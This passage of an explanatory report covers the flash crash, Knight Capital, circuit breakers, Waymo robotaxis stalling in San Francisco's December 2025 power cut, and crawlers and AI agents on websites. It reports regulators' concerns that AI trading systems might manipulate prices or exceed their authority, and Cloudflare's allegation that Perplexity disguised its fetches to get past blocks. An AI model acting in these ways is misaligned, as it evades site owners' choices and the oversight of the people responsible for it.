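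In 2015, US authorities charged another suspect, the London-based trader Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. On the day of the crash, his program maintained sell orders worth $170 million to over $200 million, between 20% and 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini.

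But he withdrew these orders at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues, writing some months before his admission, judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. His orders were several price steps away from the current price, and on the days they examined, imbalances that far from it had little or no effect on later prices. They found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data, though they could not rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders. His admission settled the legal case, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened without him.

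Another explanation involves arbitrage, in which traders keep prices in line by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* presents suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down, leaving a large seller with only the buyers on one exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

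The benefit of the five-second pause is also disputed. CME Group credits it with starting the recovery, and prices did turn almost at once. Aldrich and colleagues offer a preliminary hypothesis involving a change in the data feed shortly after the pause. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label them as late, so traders could again tell old prices from current ones. That correction may have brought buyers back, and the pause may have helped to make it possible.

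### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Many controls work regardless of why a program misbehaves, so regulators could act before the dispute was settled. They can intervene earliest at the broker, the firm through which an order reaches the exchange. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block orders that look erroneous or duplicated, or that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

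Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, was subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers in the preceding days but missed the last one. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that routine on.

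The old routine divided a customer's order into many small ones, and a counter stopped it when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the routine. When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending small orders even after customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

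Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old routine, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. The staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair this one while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old routine there too.

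The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by nearly $150 million a minute and passed $2 million in under a second. Enforcing such a tight limit might have interrupted normal business. At that rate, a $200 million limit that automatically blocked new orders would have stopped the server after about 80 seconds.

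Comparing the orders entering and leaving the server would have caught the fault even sooner. Only Knight could have done this, since an exchange cannot tell how many shares a broker's customers asked for. A price limit would have been less useful. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but in most of the 154 the price moved less.

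The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The loss was almost 40 times the fine. Nobody at Knight had weighed a gain from breaking the rule against a penalty, so a larger fine might have changed little. The firm had reviewed its controls and believed they complied, but it had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, without considering what would happen if the order router failed.

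### European duties to test and to stop

European Union rules that have applied since January 2018 cover several of the steps Knight missed. They are part of MiFID II, the EU's law on financial markets, and Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the details for firms that use trading algorithms.

A firm must test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. It must establish that the algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working when markets are under stress. Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm must set limits on its activity, such as the number of products it trades and the size of its positions. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

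During trading, staff must monitor the algorithms in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest.

A kill function cancels orders that have not yet led to trades. It would have limited Knight's loss if someone had used it early, but it could not have undone the trades of the first few minutes. Cancelling every order can also expose a firm to new losses, for example if it has bought shares but not yet made the offsetting sale. Staff who fear those losses may hesitate, which is a reason to agree beforehand on the conditions for stopping.

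### A price band on a single stock

US exchanges also limit how fast each stock's price can move, because controls at the broker cannot stop a fall that results from many firms' permitted orders. The SEC approved this system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, on 31 May 2012, and the exchanges introduced it in stages from 2013.

The system calculates a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and forbids trades more than a set percentage above or below it. For stocks that closed above $3 the previous day, Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives a band of 5% for the more heavily traded group and 10% for the others. Cheaper stocks have wider bands.

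For a heavily traded stock with a reference price of $100, trades can take place from $95 to $105. If a large sell program uses up the buy orders, the following happens:

1. The price falls to $95. Buyers may still offer $94.90, but the exchanges will not carry out a trade at that price.
2. If the cheapest shares on offer cost $95 and nobody is willing to pay that, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
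3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within that time, or the sellers cancel their orders, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a pause of five minutes, which applies on all exchanges. According to the website of the LULD Plan, the exchange may extend it by another five.
5. An auction sets a new price. If that is $92, the new band runs from $87.40 to $96.60.

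The 15 seconds help distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a lasting change in what people think the stock is worth. If the price fell only because one program sold too fast, bargain hunters have time to buy at $95. If the company has announced terrible news, nobody will buy at that price, and the auction lets it fall further. *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes the pauses as a way to accommodate such "more fundamental price moves".

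Because the reference price follows the market, the band limits how fast a stock's price can fall but not how far. If a stock loses 1% every minute, its average price over the past five minutes is only about 2.5% above the current price. At that rate, the stock can lose a quarter of its value in half an hour while staying inside its band.

A price band prevents a stock worth $40 from trading at one cent a few minutes later. In November 2010, the SEC also banned the placeholder orders behind such trades, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, a financial industry association.

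### Halting the whole market

The US had market-wide halts before 2010, but they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies. The Dow fell slightly less than that in the flash crash. Since 2013, the halts have depended on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
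| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The flash crash would probably have triggered the first of these halts. The 15-minute halt would have given people time to find out what was happening, but it would also have kept the market closed while the E-mini was recovering without help.

The new thresholds first took effect in March 2020, when fear of the COVID-19 pandemic triggered the 7% halt on four days. Trading resumed each time, and the day's fall never reached 13%. These falls reflected real news about the economy, so a halt could not be expected to reverse them, as the 2010 pause may have reversed the flash crash.

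A market-wide halt applies to all exchanges at once. When only one exchange stops, sellers can move to the others, where there may be even fewer buyers. CME Group asked for uniform rules for this reason in 2010, after its own pause had covered the E-mini but not the shares that make up the underlying index.

### When halts did harm

On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. Price bands then halted trading in some securities so often that they obstructed the recovery. In a study later that year, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets and trades like a share, so its price should stay close to the value of the basket.

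Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying the fund when it is too cheap and selling those shares. That morning, trading in many of the shares had not yet opened or was paused, so market makers could neither calculate the basket's value nor sell the shares. They withdrew, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. One of the largest funds that follow the S&P 500 briefly lost about a quarter of its value, while the index was down around 5%.

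After a pause, the new price band was centred on the distorted reopening price. A fund that reopened far too low could then hit the upper limit as its price recovered, triggering another pause. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions so that a stock stays closed until buyers and sellers meet at a price within a gradually widening range. The original band treated each security separately, although the price of one depended on being able to trade the others.

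A market-wide circuit breaker took effect in China in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day when the index moved by 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first trading day. It hit them again on 7 January after only about 15 minutes of actual trading, and the regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

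The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Once a 5% fall had triggered the first halt, a 7% fall would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed.

### The rush to sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of a threshold to attract prices. Suppose a trader would lose 0.5% by selling in a hurry, and expects to lose 3% if the market closes before the sale. Selling at once is better if the chance of a closure is above 0.5/3, or one in six. Each hurried sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a closure for everyone else.

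Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 theoretical work showed that a circuit breaker can lead traders to sell earlier, which makes a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the breaker raises volatility as prices near the threshold.

The effect is hard to confirm in real markets because prices near a threshold often reach it anyway. If prices move at random with a standard deviation of one percentage point over the next half hour, a market down 3% has about a 5% chance of touching the 5% threshold in that time. The chance is 32% for a market down 4% and 62% for one down 4.5%. A researcher therefore has to show that prices accelerate more than they would have without the breaker.

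Studies of individual markets disagree on whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit, which is known as the magnet effect. Cho and colleagues (2003) found the effect at the upper daily limit on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, but only weak evidence of it at the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that hits its limit goes into an auction of about five minutes. A working group of US exchanges and other firms reviewed the halts of March 2020 and did not find a significant magnet effect, although the exchanges were judging their own system.

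The length of the halt may explain part of this difference. A trader has little reason to panic over a five-minute halt, but could lose a good deal if the market closes until the next day. China's regulator said its breaker was not the main cause of the slump but did produce some magnet effect. That is plausible, but China's currency was also falling that week and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so two days of trading are too few to separate the causes.

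### Official views on AI agents and shared models

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether these controls will be enough for AI systems that choose their own trades. Their main concern is correlated behaviour. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms relying on the same few models or data sources could take similar positions and then all sell during the same shock.

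The committee also considered the possibility that a more autonomous system trained to make money could learn to cause turmoil if turmoil is profitable, or could manipulate prices without its managers intending or noticing it. The committee did not attribute any market crash to such a system.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, found in October 2025 that its members were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. The members lacked data on how much firms depend on the same suppliers. Without such data, a regulator cannot estimate how correlated firms' trades are.

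In its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warns brokers that an AI agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a decision. It suggests that firms consider where a person should approve an agent's actions, how to record those actions, and how to restrict what the agent can do. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

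Some existing controls carry over easily to language models. A broker's limit on capital applies to an order whether a person, a fixed algorithm or a language model produced it. Testing carries over less well, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation, and its supplier may update it without the trading firm's involvement. European firms must retest an algorithm after a substantial update, but they can do so only if they know the model has changed.

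Controls at individual firms also do little to stop many firms from acting alike. Thirty firms might use the same model, each with orders within its limits and a working kill function. Unusual prices could then lead all thirty to stop trading and withdraw their buy orders at the same time, as many trading programs did in 2010.

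## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Cars that run the same software can also stop at the same time. A stopped car does more harm than a share whose trading is halted, because it still takes up road that others need. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, came to a standstill at junctions. Waymo's software had a rule for dark traffic lights that had worked in smaller power cuts, but so many of its cars had never met dark lights at once.

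### What happened on 20 December

The power cut began that Saturday afternoon with a fire at a substation. About 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Videos showed robotaxis stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some before a junction and others in the middle of one, where drivers had to swerve around them.

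Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending its service, Mission Local (2025) reported, and the cars returned to the roads on Sunday afternoon. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Like the random delays for car chargers, this staggering kept the cars from all moving at once.

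Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 vehicles, so many cars must have stopped more than once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, seems to confuse stops with cars when it refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis".

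Waymo has not said how many different cars stopped. In January, its lawyer called the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). The company also declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. The 1,593 stops total at least 53 hours, counting two minutes for each.

In at least 63 cases, someone had to go to the car and move it, and the city's emergency crews did this themselves at least twice. SFCTA also records that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo had earlier spoken of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A supervisor quoted in Wang's *San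 Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) said that buses were also stuck behind robotaxis.

City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

It is harder to say how much the robotaxis slowed other traffic, because the published figures do not separate the delays they added from those the dark traffic signals caused. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the signals, which would have caused long delays even without its cars.

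### How the cars were meant to cope

Regulators approve a driverless car for a set of conditions called its operational design domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, within a mapped area. It excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Apart from the map, these conditions have not changed since March 2025, so they also applied during the power cut. They do not exclude dark traffic lights, so the cars were probably operating within their approval when they stopped. The conditions describe what a single car may encounter, without limiting how many cars may encounter it at once.

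A car that meets conditions outside its approved limits must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a controlled stop. A car that cannot interpret a junction is generally safer standing still than driving through it. The rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* call for manufacturers to explain how a car whose driving system fails would move out of the traffic lanes, but only "to the extent practicable".

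The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as an acceptable stop. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the class of vehicles that need a person ready to take over, even though its maker presents it as not needing one.

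Waymo's cars can also get help from remote workers, who give advice but do not steer. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a worker. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They cause little trouble when there are few cars and power cuts are small.

On 20 December, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, according to the company. But the power cut caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, which created a backlog, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

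### How single stops block a whole route

As an invented example, suppose an ambulance has to cross ten junctions, each with an independent 1% chance of being impassable because of a stopped car. The ambulance has a 90% chance of a clear route. If the chance at each junction rises to 20%, the chance of a clear route falls to 11%. A real driver can often squeeze past or take another street, but the example shows how quickly the risk at each junction adds up over a trip across the city.

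Each stop may still be the safest choice for the people in that car, so testing one car at one dark junction would reveal nothing wrong, even if the test were repeated many times on different days. To find the problem, a tester would have to simulate the whole fleet, the surrounding traffic and the remote staff together.

Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes the order in which staff answer requests for help important. If car A is stuck behind car B, advising A to proceed achieves nothing until B has moved. A system that treats each car as an independent case may answer A's request first because it came first.

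### The queue for human help

Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). Its fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles around the time of the power cut (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026), so there was roughly one person for every 36 cars. This ratio can work well as long as the cars rarely need help and need it at different times.

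Suppose that the staff can clear 40 requests a minute and normally receive about 20. If the cars' requests are independent, the number varies by only four or five from one minute to the next, so the staff almost never fall behind. But if a power cut makes many cars need help at once and requests rise to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute.

| Time since the lights went out | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
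|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

The staff still take as long as before to answer each request, and nearly all of the delay comes from waiting in line. If requests fell back to 20 a minute after ten minutes, the staff would need another ten minutes to clear the 200 requests already waiting. In a fleet of 800, the queue could not keep growing at this rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but most of the fleet would be standing still by the time the growth slowed.

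The staff's attention was thus a shared resource, like the road. Each request made one car's decision a little safer but made all the other cars wait longer. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge had also delayed answers on its line for first responders, so emergency services were competing for the staff's attention too. Reserving a few staff for that line could have prevented the delay.

Waymo alone ran all of these cars, so this was not an open environment. It still lost effective oversight for a while because it had too few people to answer the requests.

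The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and CBS News says that the cars lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Both problems may have occurred in different parts of the city, but they need different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection to them.

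### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

In the invented example, the update would need to cut requests from 60 a minute to below 40 for the queue to shrink. Without the update, Waymo would need at least 50% more capacity just to stop the queue growing. Reducing requests is therefore attractive, and the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the checks were unnecessary. But the update also removes a human check when the streets are least normal. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, the whole fleet may make the same mistake.

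Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut off mobile networks at once, and knowing about the power cut would solve only part of the problem. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity to respond.

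### Permits and rules for whole fleets

California's state government, not its cities, licenses driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether they are safe enough for public roads, and companies that charge for rides also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission has separate requirements for paid services with and without a safety driver (CPUC, 2026). Both agencies looked into the power cut, and the commission questioned Waymo at a conference in January 2026.

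The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They were only partly a response to the power cut, since the legislature had passed the law behind several of them in 2024 and the DMV had published its first draft that August. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy its cars commercially. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. It needs new approval before it expands to a new area or type of road.

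Other rules apply once the cars are in service.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer officials within 30 seconds | In force from 1 July 2026 |
| Emergency geofencing | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | In force from 1 July 2026 |
| Notice of non-compliance | Police can report a car's traffic violation to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV | 1 January or 1 July 2026 (accounts differ) |
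| Immobilisation reports | The company must report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to drive or retrieve them | Adopted 28 April 2026 |
| Targeted restrictions | The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car | Adopted 28 April 2026 |

The California State Assembly says the notices started in January, while the news aggregator Particle News says they started in July. July seems more likely, because the DMV did not adopt the procedure until April.

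The 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. The geofencing rule might have helped less during the power cut. It requires the company to send the instruction within two minutes, but a car can take much longer to leave, especially if it is boxed in or has no mobile connection. An order covering a third of the city would also send many cars onto the same exit roads.

The notices are a weak sanction. A manufacturer has 72 hours to forward one to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to report itself. The rules also set no fine, though a human driver would get a ticket and could eventually lose their licence.

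The reporting rule counts a stop as an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve the car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives advice and drives on does not count. The 63 retrievals on 20 December would probably have counted, but most of the 1,593 stops would not. The reports that companies do file should still be useful, because companies must state how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once.

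Targeted restrictions give the DMV an option between a warning and a ban, much like the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. Before 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet that October, the DMV took away the company's driverless permit, and Cruise never got it back.

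### Later incidents in 2026

None of the later incidents was similar enough to the power cut to show whether Waymo's update works, but they do test the broader claim that Waymo's cars can handle unusual conditions without getting in the way.

On 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency rules took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Human drivers were stuck too, so Waymo did not cause all of the congestion. But the date and place of the fireworks were public, so the disruption was much easier to plan for than a substation fire. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie asked the state what it could do.

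On freeways, the cars instead kept going when they should have stopped. Waymo paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It resumed the service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

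On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". This finding let it act without the usual 30 days' notice. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures taken after May. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo kept its service on ordinary streets but suspended freeway trips in other states too.

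The case shows the value of tailoring a restriction to the fault. The restriction protected freeway workers within a week, and passengers in the city could still use the taxis. The case also shows that when a company says it has corrected a fault, the correction needs to be checked on the road.

In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. In November, several of its cars stalled on a flooded street in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Making the cars bolder in general would therefore reduce stalling but send more of them into floodwater, and making them more cautious would do the reverse.

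### Why crash rates miss blocked roads

Waymo's safety record is a serious argument in its favour. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These are its own figures, but other evidence also suggests that serious harm is rare. Since 2021, companies testing or running autonomous vehicles across the United States have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

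Total crashes can grow even when the crash rate is low. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. If the rate fell by a quarter, for example, the cars would have to drive four times as far for crashes to triple. The rate is the right figure for comparing a robotaxi with a human driver on the same trip, but the total matters more to a city's hospitals.

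Neither figure measures what happened on 20 December. A car stopped at a junction adds no miles and usually no crashes. Crash statistics also leave out the people outside the car whom it delays, such as a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found both fewer risks from human driving and new disruption for emergency services.

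Stopping when unsure probably also helps keep the crash rate low, so a regulator that looked only at crashes would give companies a reason to make their cars stop more often. To measure how stopped cars affect everyone else, it would need to know how many minutes they block traffic lanes, how many are stuck at the same time, and how long they delay emergency vehicles. The problem would be hard to see in yearly averages, because a fleet can go months without blocking anyone and then block much of a city in one evening.

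## Crawlers and AI agents on public websites: requests, limits, payment and access rights

Anyone can send a program to a public website without a licence, whereas California requires one from companies that put driverless cars on its streets. Many of the programs sent to websites are crawlers, which follow links from page to page and copy what they find, to build a search engine or train a language model. Others are agents that fetch a few pages to answer a question someone has just asked, or that log in to an online shop and place an order. All of them use the site's servers, which the site's owner pays for.

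Server capacity, like the capacity of a power line, is free again as soon as the requests stop. Crawlers and agents also depend on site owners' willingness to publish openly, which recovers more slowly. An owner who puts pages behind a login because of one aggressive crawler also shuts out readers, archivists and well-behaved crawlers. A crawler's operator bears almost none of the cost of what it takes, whereas each user in the earlier model of a commons bears c/n of it.

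### What the traffic costs

Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. This figure measures data sent, not visits. They attributed the growth mostly to automated programs.

Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so those pages take fewer resources to send. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers request all pages, including those that only the central data centres hold.

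The extra load from crawlers also leaves less capacity for surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also watched a long video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour. The engineers found that crawlers had already raised the normal level of traffic before the surge.

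A single crawler can cause trouble for smaller sites. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost over $5,000 in bandwidth. In a 2025 survey by an association of open-access repositories, more than 90% of the 66 respondents said aggressive bots were visiting them, though repositories with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer.

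Counts of bot traffic depend on telling bots from people. Wikimedia revised its detection method in 2025 and found that bots built to look human had caused much of an apparent rise in readership that May and June. After the correction, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The Foundation attributed the fall partly to AI systems that answer questions directly, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteer editors and donors.

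Website owners also seem to be becoming less willing to publish openly. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed common AI training collections. In one large collection, owners had fully closed more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources to AI crawlers, mostly within a single year. They did this through robots.txt, a file that crawlers are free to ignore.

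### robots.txt

The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994. It is a text file at a fixed address on a website that lists which parts of the site each crawler should stay out of. A crawler looks for its name in the file, then checks the rules under that name before fetching a page.

In 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version of robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a website asks crawlers not to visit. According to the standard, these rules are not a form of access control. The server sends a forbidden page to any program that requests it, so the file is a norm without regimentation or sanctions. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign when he rejected a publisher's claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier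 by ignoring it. Some companies have promised to comply with robots.txt, including those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers crawling for training data.

A robots.txt file costs a site owner almost nothing, but any crawler can ignore it. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured compliance by changing the file on their university's websites and watching the traffic for 40 days. The 130 bots that identified themselves were less likely to comply when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covers a single university, and bots that identify themselves probably comply more often than those that don't.

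TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from evidence that voluntary rules fail, and its customers are not typical websites. Part of the rise may also come from site owners adding rules to their robots.txt files, which bots can break without changing their behaviour.

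Such counts also depend on whether robots.txt applies to a page that an agent fetches because a user asked for it. Google and Perplexity say in their documentation that they generally ignore the file for these fetches. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to them, while Anthropic lets site owners use the file to block both its user-directed fetcher and its crawlers.

The argument for an exemption is that a person may open the same page in a browser, and browsers have never checked robots.txt. How often people ask questions also limits the number of fetches. Site owners reply that one question can trigger dozens of fetches, which they pay for without getting a visitor who might see an advertisement or subscribe. They also have to take the company's word that a person prompted the request.

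Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them protection from bots, tested Perplexity in 2025. It set up new sites that no search engine had listed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details from them. Cloudflare also reported that after it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, it saw requests that appeared to come from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages for users, and that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of another company's browser service.

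The test cannot settle whether user requests deserve an exemption, because Cloudflare's own staff made the requests. But if Cloudflare is right about the disguise, the owners could no longer decide that for themselves.

robots.txt also controls only where a crawler goes, not what its operator does with the copy. An owner may welcome a search engine but object to AI training, even if one company does both with the same crawler. In January 2025, the IETF formed a working group to define a vocabulary for such preferences, which owners could publish in robots.txt or send along with each page. The group missed its original deadline of August 2025 amid disagreement over which uses to distinguish, and its specifications were still drafts at the start of 2026. They too would express a preference that nobody has to follow.

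### Rate limits

A server can limit how fast each client sends requests. In a common design, each client has an account that gains one credit a second, up to ten, and each request uses one credit. A client can therefore make ten quick requests, but after that only one a second. The server answers any request beyond that with an error message.

This works well against one careless crawler, but much less well against an operator with many identities. The table shows how long it takes to copy a site of 5 million pages, ignoring the initial ten credits.

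| Identities | Requests per second | Time to copy the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58 days |
| 100 | 100 | 14 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 minutes |

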